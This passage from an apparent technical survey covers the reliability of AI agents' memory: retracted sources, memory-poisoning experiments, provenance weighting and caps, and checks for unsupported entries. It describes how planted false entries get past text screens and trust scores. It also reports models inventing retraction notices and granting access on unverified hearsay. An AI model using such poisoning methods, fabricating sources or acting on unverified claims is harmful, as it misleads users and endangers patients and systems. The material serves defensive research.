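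Errors also arise in matching the entry to the record. An entry without a DOI can be matched only by details such as title and year. Gracia used these to search peS2o, a collection of scientific texts for training language models, for 38,422 retracted papers and found 12,651 matches. In a first check, 25 of 30 matches were correct, which was below the pass mark. In a larger check, 145 of 150 were correct. At that rate, about 420 of all the matches were wrong, and some of those pointed to another publication of the same work. An agent that relied on such matches would mark sound papers as retracted. Gracia also had to exclude short or non-unique titles, so an entry with such a title may not be checked at all. A matching title therefore justifies only a closer look, while a matching DOI with consistent details can justify a flag.

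The check also has to be repeated. If an agent stores a finding in January and the journal retracts the article in March, a check made only in January will miss the retraction.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for systems that write scientific reports:

*R* = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all works cited as support)

A system that cites 500 works, one of them retracted, scores 0.998. According to the paper, many systems will probably score about this high because retractions are rare in the literature as a whole. The paper recommends testing on contested questions, where retractions are concentrated. The score also counts every citation equally, so a retracted trial on which the main recommendation depends lowers it no more than one cited in passing.

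### What models remember about retractions

Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted works badly, though it would be simpler than a lookup. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models, without internet access, on 161 retracted articles that had drawn a great deal of public attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models received each article's title and abstract and were asked whether it had been retracted. The answer was no for 82% of the articles with GPT OSS 120B, 84% with Gemma 3 27B and 88% with DeepSeek R1 70B. The results are probably worse for less famous papers.

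A model that did recognise a retraction usually gave a wrong or vague reason. The three models also tended to recognise the same articles, which suggests they had learned something about those few. For the other articles, the models often answered that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction, as though they had searched only the text they were given.

To measure false alarms, Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 non-retracted articles. Given the full text, the models wrongly declared a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. About 47,000 other answers were missing or in the wrong format. Given only the title and abstract, the models wrongly declared a retraction in 28 of a similar number of usable answers (0.06%).

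Even that false-alarm rate is too high for a useful check, because retractions are rare. If 20 of 10,000 papers in a knowledge base had been retracted, a model with 15% recall, the average for these three, would find 3 of them and raise about 6 false alarms. Two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, and 17 retracted papers would stay in use.

In some false alarms, the model also invented a retraction notice. One notice included a journal, a date, a partial DOI and three supposedly overlapping papers, but only the article's title was correct. If an agent stored that answer while checking for invalid sources, it would add false information to its knowledge base.

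Models can't tell from an article's content whether it has been retracted, either. When Thelwall used Gemma to check articles for clear errors of method, it flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal. However, models can detect explicit labels. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to be retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models correctly reported the retraction in eight of nine answers.

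### Corrected errors in training data

One possible reason the models lack this information is that corrections do not reach their training data. In an October 2026 study, Gracia measured this in four public datasets. Gracia preregistered each step, recording in advance the question, the method, the expected result and the pass mark for an accuracy check.

In a legal training dataset, a search could tell the original wording from the corrected wording for 2,082 corrections to EU law, and 1,989 of those passages (95.5%) still had the error. Of 100 randomly sampled corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. The scientific collection peS2o held roughly 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of a checked sample, the collection had no record of the retraction.

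Six of the accuracy checks failed. The search rule for EU law was right in only 24 of 30 cases. Gracia revised it after seeing the errors, and the new rule passed with 30 of 30. The 95.5% depends on this revised rule. The plan to estimate how often corrected errors circulate on the web failed its check twice, so Gracia replaced it with a minimum count of 124 among 1,764 corrections. The title matching described above missed its pass mark once. Counting citations of retracted papers inside peS2o failed because the collection contains almost no reference lists. Gracia repeated the count in OpenAlex and found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers were cited at least a year after retraction, but a reading of how the later works used them also failed its check.

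Claude, an AI model, made nearly all the readings and judgments. A law student reviewed only the legal examples and a few other passages. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. The published list of failures makes the study easier to judge, and the main result for EU law is so far from zero that moderate errors would not overturn it.

Gracia then tested five models on 59 of the corrected passages. Without documents, they gave the erroneous version in 45% of the answers that committed to one version. Shown both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and the four larger models mostly chose whichever came second. When each version was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly in 99 to 100% of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, in 65%.

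The labelled test was easy because the prompt nearly stated the answer. It still supports a simple knowledge base design in which a program looks up each source's status and places the result next to the entry when the model reads it. The study does not show that the models' errors came from the datasets. A comparison between a model trained on legal text and its base model found no sign of this, contrary to Gracia's prediction.

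### Assistants that search

An assistant that searches for sources could find a paper's retraction notice, but tests show that such tools often missed it. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to the copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none mentioned a retraction. Consensus has since begun to use retraction data from publishers, data aggregators and Retraction Watch.

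*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI products between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, did so for none. The scoring was strict, so an answer that said "heavily criticized" instead of "retracted" counted as wrong. But retracted papers also appeared without a warning in the topic overviews, for two of the 15 papers with Microsoft Copilot and for eight with SciSpace. When the researchers repeated their questions, the rating of Consensus's answer changed about one time in four.

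Assistants can also wrongly flag valid papers by authors with a bad record. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports a test in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. Fifty were retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, fifty were valid papers by him, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. The chatbots seem to have treated the author's reputation as evidence about each paper.

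All these products have changed since 2025, so the figures don't describe current versions. But the tests show that a tool with access to a search engine doesn't necessarily check the status of what it finds.

### References to documents that never existed

To check whether a reference is invented, a program looks up its DOI and compares the title, authors and year in the DOI record with those in the reference. If the DOI leads to a different article, or to none, the program searches for the title, because a real document may have a faulty reference. When Labenbacher and colleagues screened for invented references, they counted a publication as invented if it did not exist or nobody could verify it, and recorded a wrong first author or journal as a lesser error.

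Failing to find a record of a source is weaker evidence against it than finding a retraction. Price lists, internal reports and many older books have no DOI, so a rule that rejects every source without one would discard most of what a hospital's agent has stored about the hospital's pharmacy. If a search finds no record, the entry should be flagged with a request for a copy of the document. A successful search shows that the document exists, but not that it supports the entry's claim.

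### Estimating reliability from agreement

No registry covers a pharmacy's messages or a supplier's catalogue. Truth discovery is a family of methods for such sources. It estimates the reliability of each source and the confidence in each claim from one another, on the assumption that reliable sources tend to make true claims. A simple version starts with equal reliabilities and repeats two steps:

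*c*(*v*) = sum of *r*(*s*) over the sources that give value *v* / sum of *r*(*s*) over all sources that answer the same question

*r*(*s*) = average of *c*(*v*) over all the values that source *s* gives

Here *c* is the confidence in a value and *r* the reliability of a source. In the hospital example, suppose that E5 and E6 describe the same product, that both sources also give the number of tablets in a box, and that a delivery note gives only that number:

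| Source | Tablet strength | Tablets per box |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 20 mg | 10 |
| Catalogue | 40 mg | 12 |
| Delivery note | – | 10 |

Every source starts with a reliability of 0.8. For the box, the value 10 gets a confidence of 1.6/2.4 = 0.67 and the value 12 gets 0.33. For the strength, the two values tie at 0.8/1.6 = 0.50. The pharmacy's new reliability is the average of 0.50 and 0.67, which is 0.58, while the catalogue gets 0.42 and the delivery note 0.67. In the next round, the confidence in 20 mg rises to 0.58/(0.58 + 0.42) = 0.58, which breaks the tie. The catalogue's value for the strength loses because the other two sources contradicted the catalogue on the box, which lowered its reliability.

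Further rounds push the confidence in 20 mg towards 1 without any new evidence. The result should therefore be used as a ranking, not as the probability that the tablet contains 20 mg. The method also assumes that the majority is right and that the sources are independent, so it gives too much weight to sources that share an origin.

A source's reliability can be estimated without knowing the correct answers, by comparing its claims with those of other sources. In 1979 Dawid and Skene did this for doctors who had assessed the same patients. Their method alternated between estimating the correct assessments and estimating each doctor's error rates. In 2007 Yin, Han and Yu applied a similar alternation to conflicting websites in a method called TruthFinder. Hwang and colleagues applied the idea to retrieval in 2024 with Reliability-Aware RAG, which cross-checks sources to estimate their reliability,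 retrieves from the most reliable ones and weights their answers by reliability.

An attacker can create a false majority by planting enough observations. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, simulated a store in which four trusted observations supported a true value. A simple majority rule kept the true value against three planted observations but always failed against ten. Methods based on agreement therefore need some limit on how much weight untrusted sources can gain by repetition.

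### Why screening the text misses planted entries

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested how plain false statements in an agent's memory affect its answers to 120 questions about long chat histories. Adding three false statements per question, which made up 1.2% of the memory store, reduced the share of correct answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. All results come from one model reading entries from one memory system, which is Karunanidhi's own product.

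The damage from planted entries depends on which entries the agent retrieves. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about patient records. When the memory was otherwise empty, planted entries led GPT-4o-mini to the wrong patient in 62% of trials. With six genuine entries already stored, two of them about the same patient, the rate fell to about 7%. It rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries at a time instead of three. Tests that start from an empty memory can therefore exaggerate the danger.

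The most obvious defence is to screen the text of each entry before storing it. Karunanidhi's screen checks for signs of manipulation, such as instructions addressed to the model, and in one test set it caught 83.2% of texts with hidden instructions. It stopped none of the 360 false statements. A note that a user has 15 playlists differs from a note that the user has 20 only in the number, so a screen would already need the correct number to reject the false one.

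Having a model judge how trustworthy an entry seems does not solve this problem. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues combined such judgments with pattern checks into a trust score between 0 and 1. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries, 54 of which were planted. All 82 had the maximum score, so a later filter on that score would have removed none of them. Singh found a related weakness in a system that estimated reliability from how certain a statement sounds. False statements in a confident tone received an average estimate of 0.96. Tone can't be the basis of trust because the writer of the text controls it.

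### Adding a provenance score

An alternative is to judge an entry by the channel through which it arrived. In Karunanidhi's system, text from web pages, tools and other agents counts as untrusted, while the user's own conversation counts as internal. The label makes no judgment about truth. It enters the ranking as an extra term beside similarity:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

The trust value is 0.7 for internal entries and 0 for untrusted ones. (The full formula has three more terms, which do not affect the argument.) An untrusted entry outranks an internal one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

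0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

With the product's default weights, *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, this margin is 0.175. The planted entries were more similar to the questions than the genuine evidence by 0.32, so they still scored higher. For example, if a planted entry has a similarity of 0.90 and a genuine one 0.58, their scores are 0.54 and 0.45. Accuracy rose only from 30.0% to 31.7% with the default setting. If the setting had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 80% of the time (*p* = 0.80).

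Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widens the margin to 0.544. The same two entries now score 0.41 and 0.51, so the genuine one ranks above the planted one. A further test without planted entries showed the drawback of this change by marking the genuine evidence as untrusted, as it would be if it came from a web page.

| Weight of the trust term | Margin | Correct answers with planted entries | Correct answers when genuine evidence is untrusted |
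|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.0% | 85.8% |
| 0.15 (default) | 0.175 | 31.7% | not tested |
| 0.35 | 0.544 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

At the higher weight, the system retrieved none of the untrusted evidence for any of the 120 questions. A store with hundreds of internal entries nearly always contains enough within 0.544 in similarity to fill every retrieval slot. In 96.2% of its answers, the model at least indicated that it did not have the answer.

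Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because the advantage an attacker can gain is about as large as the normal spread of similarities in the store. This is plausible, but the test covered only two weights. A weight in between might stop these particular entries and lose less of the genuine evidence.

### Using provenance as a cap

A cap sets a limit that other qualities of the entry can't make up for. Singh's system gives each observation the lower of two values:

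*r* = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

If the channel's limit is 0.2, a statement whose wording scores 0.96 still gets 0.2. If similarity and trust are added instead, a large enough advantage in similarity can always outweigh low trust.

How well the cap resists repetition depends on where it is set. When a fact has two possible values, each observation multiplies the odds of the value it reports by *r*/(1 − *r*). If the four trusted observations have *r* = 0.9, they multiply the odds of the true value by 9⁴ = 6,561. Fifty planted observations capped at 0.5 have no effect because they multiply the odds of the false value by 1⁵⁰ = 1. Capped at 0.55, they multiply those odds by about 23,000, which outweighs the trusted observations. In the simulation, the defence likewise held against any number of planted observations with caps up to 0.5 and failed with caps above about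 0.55. With a cap of 0.2, fifty planted observations never changed the stored belief, whereas they changed it every time under the three methods without a provenance cap.

With two possible values, though, a cap below 0.5 makes the system treat every report from a weak source as evidence against the value it reports, which is the mistake described earlier for retracted trials. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel capped at 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. With a cap of exactly 0.5, the system would in this case ignore the source instead of believing the opposite, but it would still lose the correction.

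The defence also needs correct labels, which Singh assigned by hand, using synthetic data. When a planted statement passed through a trusted tool and took on that tool's trust level, the attacks again succeeded every time. They failed only when the statement kept the low trust level of its original source. An agent therefore has to carry the label through every summary and tool call, which requires a record of parent entries like the one in MemLineage. Singh tested this in simulation but did not build it for a working agent.

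Karunanidhi proposes a different cap, which limits how many retrieved entries may be untrusted. Planted entries could not exceed this limit, however similar they were to the question, and genuine untrusted evidence would not disappear entirely. Nobody has tested the idea on this data. The planted entries took up three of the 15 retrieved places, so a limit of three would have changed nothing. Under a lower limit, they might still push out genuine untrusted evidence that was less similar to the question.

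### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most entries in most stores are harmless, so a defence mostly checks genuine material. Karunanidhi tested detectors on harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks. Two widely used detectors flagged 42.8% of them, while a simple set of rules flagged 1.5%. An agent using those two detectors would have difficulty storing conversations about computer security, which often contain such words.

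In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences three times each on five ordinary conversations with 255 questions. A filter for suspicious phrases never fired. Neither did a provenance check, but the conversations carried no information about origin, so this result can't be generalised to other such checks. A model that screened each message before storage blocked 0.4% of them and used 1.5% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. In the fourth defence, a model judged each memory at retrieval without seeing the question or the original message. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged and used 3.0% more tokens.

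None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik reported a loss of 4.4 points for the check at retrieval, but about two-thirds of that loss came from using a different model in the defended runs.

Accuracy does not capture all the harm done by the check at retrieval, which withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, the review found that the content justified dropping only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question and dropped without good reason. In three of those 26 cases, the agent gave a wrong answer where the undefended agent had given the right one.

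## Claims stored without enough support

An entry can come from a genuine source, contradict nothing else in the store and still go beyond the evidence. E4, the agent's own note that X is safe for kidney patients, is the simplest case because it was stored with no evidence.

### What support means

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, treat an entry as a conclusion that must follow from the records the agent had when it wrote the entry. They break an entry *m* into obligations, the claims, relations and qualifications that must all hold for the entry to hold. If *O*(*m*) is the set of obligations and *E* the evidence, then

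*E* supports *m* if and only if every *o* in *O*(*m*) follows from *E*.

For example, the claim "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved, that there was a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move.

Two questions about each obligation separate an unsupported claim from a contradicted one:

| Does any evidence entail the claim? | Does any evidence refute it? | Verdict |
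|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supported |
| No | Yes | Contradicted |
| No | No | Unsupported |
| Yes | Yes | Ambiguous |

Nothing in the hospital's store entails or refutes E4, so E4 is unsupported. A trial that found that X harms kidney patients would contradict it. Whether E4 is false depends on how X affects these patients, not on what the store contains. E4 is unsupported even though it expresses no uncertainty. The entry "Nobody has tested X in kidney patients" does express uncertainty, but a trial report that lists kidney disease as a reason for exclusion could help to support it.

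The verdict also depends on where the checker looks. E4 cites nothing, but the full report of the trial behind E1 might contain a table on kidney patients. A checker should therefore search for support when a citation is missing, and call the entry unsupported only if the search fails.

An entry is harder to judge when each of its parts has support. Suppose the hospital's records show a plan to start kidney patients on X in May, and fewer bleeds among kidney patients this spring. If the agent stores "Switching kidney patients to X reduced their bleeds", it has turned a plan into a completed action and added a causal claim. Liu and Zhao found similar entries in the output of ordinary memory software. In one conversation, a speaker was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months. The software stored that he had been learning the violin for about four months.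 This entry passed a check against the passages the software had cited, and only a search of the wider conversation revealed the mistake.

### How a guess becomes a stored fact

An agent can save its own inference as if it were an observation. E4 may have started when the agent read that few patients in a trial had side effects, concluded that X was safe for kidney patients too, and saved the conclusion without the reasoning. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often such guesses fail. Its memory system for chat assistants stores ambiguous remarks and guesses about a user's traits or goals as hypotheses, and promotes a hypothesis to a fact once it has enough support. In LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations, the system created an average of 123 hypotheses and promoted 43 of them with a precision of 0.78, so roughly nine of the 43 new facts were wrong even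 though the system had waited for support.

Consolidation can also make a tentative remark sound certain. Kwon (2026) tested this in *Manufactured Confidence* with two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to extract facts from conversations. Each received five versions of a casual message saying that a user named Alice, whose true access level was "viewer", had become an administrator. Both products turned all five messages into flat statements, such as one that Alice was promoted to admin around 19 June 2026. A control system that stored each message verbatim kept the record that a user had said it. Kwon then ran mem0 with four extraction models, and each produced a flat statement from at least four of the five messages.

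The products removed the sign that the claim was only somebody's remark. Kwon describes this as the loss of a hedge, although the five messages contain no word like "probably" or "reportedly". A smaller test with explicit hedges gave mixed results. Zep, which stores memory as a knowledge graph, did not turn "probably an admin" into an unqualified fact for any of twelve people. However, it turned a rumour into an unqualified fact for eleven of the twelve, and did the same with a claim attributed to someone else for all twelve.

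Repeated rewriting seems to make the problem worse. Liu and Zhao followed entries through four rounds of consolidation and counted how many had altered an event's timing or its status as planned, uncertain or done. When Gemma-4-31B wrote the entries, the share with altered timing rose from 8.4% at extraction to 69.7%, and the share with altered certainty or status rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen3-30B, both shares ended above 90%. The entries and settings also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

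The loss of a hedge matters because it changes what agents do. Kwon placed differently worded versions of the false claim in front of five models and had each decide on 72 access requests:

| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly granted (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% |
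| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 68–81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0–1% |

The 81% is calculated over all requests that the false claim would have authorised but the true level did not. Naming a source made little difference, except with Claude Haiku, which relied on the claim less when it came from a user. The word "probably" made a large difference, but "reportedly" made almost none. In a follow-up test, only GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, discounted hearsay well, wrongly granting 5% of requests. The requests were constructed and all concerned one invented person, so the order of the wordings is more informative than the exact percentages.

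Finally, an agent can combine separate facts into a stronger claim, as in the violin example. To see how many entries lack support for any reason, Liu and Zhao examined 400 unedited entries, half from the LoCoMo conversations and half from the HaluMem-Medium conversations. The passages the memory software cited were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0% of the HaluMem-Medium entries. A search of the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of these insufficiently supported entries. Of the 391 entries with a clear verdict after the search, 313 were supported and 78, or 20%, were unsupported or contradicted.

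Language models assigned these verdicts, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of the sample they checked. The search returned at most twelve extra passages per entry, so it may have missed some support, although Liu and Zhao set aside the cases where they knew it had hit that limit. Few entries stated an explicit relation such as a cause, so the 20% mostly reflects other kinds of overstatement.

### Checking an entry claim by claim

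The usual method of checking comes from research on long answers by language models. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a generated biography into atomic facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, has a model check each fact with web searches. A share is a reasonable score for a long text, but it is not enough for a memory entry, because one unsupported claim can mislead the agent even if the other nine are sound. A check before storage therefore follows a stricter procedure:

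1. Split the entry into claims, and list its qualifications and relations too: who, when, how certain, planned or done, and what caused what.
2. For each item, retrieve evidence from the records that existed before the agent wrote the entry.
3. Test whether the item follows from this evidence as a whole.
4. Accept the entry only if every item passes.

The list for "Switching kidney patients to X reduced their bleeds" would contain the claims that the patients switched, that their bleeds fell, that the fall came after the switch, and that the switch caused it. The records support only the fall in bleeds, so the entry fails.

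Splitting an entry into atomic claims alone would miss the causal link. If two entries differ only in the word "because" and the split removes it, the checker receives the same input for both and has to give the same verdict. Liu and Zhao measured this on 512 constructed examples. They also counted how many valid entries survived when their support was spread over several passages:

| What the checker judges | Unsupported relations caught: Qwen | Gemma | Valid multi-passage entries kept: Qwen | Gemma |
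|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole entry at once | 60.8% | 93.7% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Atomic claims | 16.5% | 0% | 74.4% | 100% |
| One list of claims and links | 59.5% | – | 94.9% | 0% |
| Each obligation separately | 29.1% | 98.7% | 89.7% | 76.9% |

Splitting entries into atomic claims was the worst method for catching unsupported relations with both models. Adding the links to the list worked well with Qwen, but Gemma then rejected all 39 valid multi-passage entries. When Liu and Zhao tuned the prompts for each method, the top three methods scored within four points of one another, and the best one depended on the model. Prompt wording may therefore matter as much as how the entry is split.

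The third step needs all the evidence at once because support for a claim is often spread across several passages. Of the 107 LoCoMo entries with sufficient citations, 25 needed more than one passage to support them. For example, the claim that a box of X contains 200 mg requires both the strength of each tablet and the number of tablets in the box. If these facts are in different passages, a checker that tests one passage at a time would reject the claim.

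However, showing a model several related facts also makes it more likely to accept an unsupported connection between them. In 69 constructed cases, Qwen accepted 88.4% of unsupported combinations when the evidence contained plausible related facts. It accepted 10.1% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those facts, so the length of the evidence can't explain the errors. Qwen seems to have treated support for the individual facts as support for the connection between them.

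The fourth step makes false rejections more likely as entries get longer. If each test independently rejects 5% of valid items, a valid entry with six items passes 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. Liu and Zhao found a larger effect when a model judged the whole list in one answer. They left valid entries unchanged but added four statements known to be true to the list of things to check. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

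On the 391 natural entries, the full check, with a search of the earlier conversation and a list of obligations, gave modest results. The reported rates correspond to these counts:

| Model | Unsupported entries kept out (of 78) | Supported entries lost (of 313) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 18 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 | 8 |

With Qwen, the check discarded more good entries than bad ones. Even with Gemma, 13.5% of the remaining entries were unsupported, compared with 20% before the check. Searching the conversation helped mainly by keeping valid entries that had incomplete citations. When Gemma checked whole entries, the search reduced the number of valid entries lost from 51 to 9 but raised the share of unsupported entries that got through from 66.7% to 76.9%. None of the three models is among the strongest now available, and a stronger one might do better.

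These losses matter because a missing entry can hurt an agent as much as a distorted one. Liu and Zhao gave a model a correct entry, a distorted version or no entry, and asked questions that depended on it. The distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and the missing entry raised it by 93 to 99.5. Without the entry, a model usually reported that the information was missing, but with the distorted version it tended to give a wrong answer. A hospital would normally prefer a report of missing information to a wrong answer for E4, but perhaps not for a note that a patient is allergic to X.

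### Storing doubt instead of refusing the entry

A system that must either accept or reject every entry will lose some useful guesses. An agent investigating a server fault, for example, needs to record possible causes before it can confirm one. Storing each guess with a note of how uncertain it is avoids this loss, provided the uncertainty affects what the agent does later.

A tag is the simplest way to do this, but it is unreliable. When Kwon marked mem0's flat statements about Alice as unverified, the five models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests, down from 72%. Telling the models not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but they then passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Changing how the entry is written worked better. When Kwon told the extraction model to keep hedges and attributions, wrong decisions based on hearsay fell from 45%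 to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. However, the extraction model continued to drop some hedges. For E4, this approach would give an entry such as "X may be safe for kidney patients; the agent inferred this from a trial that did not report on them", if that is how the note arose.

PreCoMem uses a label and a number. Each entry is a fact or a hypothesis and has a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The system compares every new message with the entries it retrieves. A message that fits them strengthens them, a clear contradiction weakens them, and anything in between becomes a new hypothesis with a weight between 0.50 and 0.70. Supporting evidence of strength *η* then changes the weight to

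*w* + *η*(1 − *w*),

and the hypothesis becomes a fact when the weight reaches 0.80. If E4 started at 0.55 and each supporting message had a strength of 0.3, its weight would rise to 0.69, 0.78 and 0.85, so the third message would make it a fact. A single message with a strength of 0.6 would raise it to 0.82 at once. A language model estimates these strengths, so the threshold guarantees only one supporting message after the first. Guesses that receive no support lose weight faster and faster, and the system deletes them after about eight messages.

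Keeping hypotheses separate from beliefs improved PreCoMem's answers. On Zhong and colleagues' own test of changing preferences, accuracy settled at 84% with the hypothesis stage and 72% without it. On AMemGym, a benchmark from another group, the stage raised accuracy on questions about recently changed facts from 65.4% to 70.4%. Without the stage, the system stored ambiguous observations directly as beliefs, so these results show that waiting works better than storing them immediately. They don't show how much an agent would lose by discarding such observations.

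PreCoMem's weight lowers a hypothesis in the search ranking, but in Zhong and colleagues' description of the method, the model that writes the answer works from the texts of the retrieved entries. The model may therefore mistake a retrieved hypothesis for a fact if it is worded like one. Kwon's results make this weakness in PreCoMem's label more serious. The entry's text should also make clear that the claim is uncertain.

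A third design, used in *Belief Memory* (Liao and colleagues, 2026), stores several alternatives for the same fact, each with a weight, so the agent keeps its best guess without discarding the others. For E4, the alternatives might be that kidney patients can take the normal dose, that they need a lower one, or that they should not take X. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this design. In its simulation, six agents wrote to a shared memory, and another model answered questions from that memory alone. When the memory held one false statement and no true one, the model repeated the falsehood in 98% of 553 answers. When the memory also held a true statement, 15% of 160 answers gave only the false value and another 29% gave both values. All the cases with both statements came from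 scenarios in which an authoritative source later confirmed the truth, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

Li and colleagues also tested a judge, a language model that decides what happens to each proposed entry. It can admit the entry to the shared memory, ask for more evidence, keep it private to the agent that proposed it, or abstain. Only the first choice changes the shared memory, so other agents can't see a deferred guess. The judges did little to separate true claims from false ones:

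| Judge | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.3% | 43.5% |

The two stricter judges refused true and false claims at about the same rate. Their caution therefore discarded useful hypotheses without making the claims they admitted any more reliable. A simple rule that admitted only recent, uncontradicted claims from sources labelled as authoritative did better, admitting 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones. However, this rule depends on the label. When Li and colleagues gave a reworded false copy an authoritative label, the model that answered the questions repeated the falsehood in 70% of cases.

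### When an agent cites its own note

Suppose the agent retrieves E4 a month later while preparing a report and stores a new entry, E7: "Earlier records confirm that X is safe for kidney patients." Two entries in the store now agree, but there is still no evidence for either. A checker that searches the store for support will find each entry when it tests the other.

A system that stores weighted alternatives can raise a claim's weight without new evidence if it counts each reading of a note as a new observation. Suppose E4 starts with a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 for the opposite claim, which gives odds of 1.5. Under the updating rule in Singh's simulation, reading the note five more times at a reliability of 0.6 raises the odds to 1.5⁶ = 11.4, or a weight of 0.92. Capping the reliability of anything the agent derived from its own notes at 0.5 would prevent this.

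PreCoMem updates its weights from what the user writes, not from the assistant's replies, so the assistant can't confirm a hypothesis by repeating it. A user could still confirm the hypothesis by repeating the assistant's suggestion. An agent that works mainly with files and tools would need a similar rule to avoid treating files it wrote itself as evidence.

Judges and voting rules have to detect when two claims share an origin, which is difficult once the wording has changed. Li and colleagues tested a rule that required two independent sources and treated nearly identical texts as one source. The rule rejected every word-for-word copy of a false claim but admitted reworded copies in 72% of cases. These were copies of source documents, but an agent's paraphrase of its own note would be hard to detect for the same reason.

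It is still unclear how much damage such repetition does in practice. When Li and colleagues stopped agents running on Claude Opus 5 from reading the shared memory, the agents proposed 2.2 claims per simulation instead of 8.3, so they had made most of their claims after reading the memory. The number of false claims stayed at about 0.5. But the memory in this test accepted every claim, so repetition gave false claims no advantage. Li and colleagues did not test whether repetition helps false claims get past a rule that counts supporting entries.

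A more dependable safeguard is to record where each entry came from and count entries with the same origin only once. Liu and Zhao followed this principle in their own checks by not accepting earlier memory entries as independent evidence for claims from the same conversation. If E7 lists E4 as its parent, a program can follow that link and find that no original record supports either entry. However, knowing where a claim came from does not establish whether it is true. When Li and colleagues gave their two-source rule perfect information about copying, it rejected every copied claim, including the true ones, and still accepted false claims in 95% of cases where a second source had independently made the same mistake.

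## Outdated evidence

An outdated entry can have a genuine source, sufficient support and no contradiction in the store. For example, suppose the agent recorded E3, the price list, 60 days ago. If the manufacturer has raised the price of X since then, nothing in the entry shows it. To judge whether the entry is outdated, the agent has to rely on its age, a newer entry or another check of the source.

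### When a fact held and when the agent recorded it

Suppose the manufacturer raised the price of an X tablet from €2.00 to €2.60 on 1 March, and the hospital loaded the new list on 20 March:

| Price | Held in the world | Active in the store |
|---|---|---|
| €2.00 | until 1 March | until 20 March |
| €2.60 | from 1 March | from 20 March |

On 10 March the agent would have wrongly quoted €2.00. An accountant who asks in June what X cost on 10 March needs €2.60, which comes from the middle column. An auditor who asks why the agent recommended X on 10 March needs €2.00, the price that was active in the store. If the store keeps only one of the two times, only one of these questions can be answered.

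How quickly an entry becomes outdated depends on what it records. A date of birth recorded twenty years ago is still correct, but a note about a free hotel room may be wrong within the hour. An outdated entry, such as a patient's former address, can still correctly answer a question about the past. PACMI, the memory system by Wang and colleagues, therefore ranks entries according to whether the question is about the present or the past. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 to the retrieval score of an active entry and subtracts 0.22 from the score of a superseded one. For a question about the past, it favours superseded entries. This works only if the system correctly identifies which period the question is about, and a question like "Which address do we have for her?" could be about either.

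### Expiry by age

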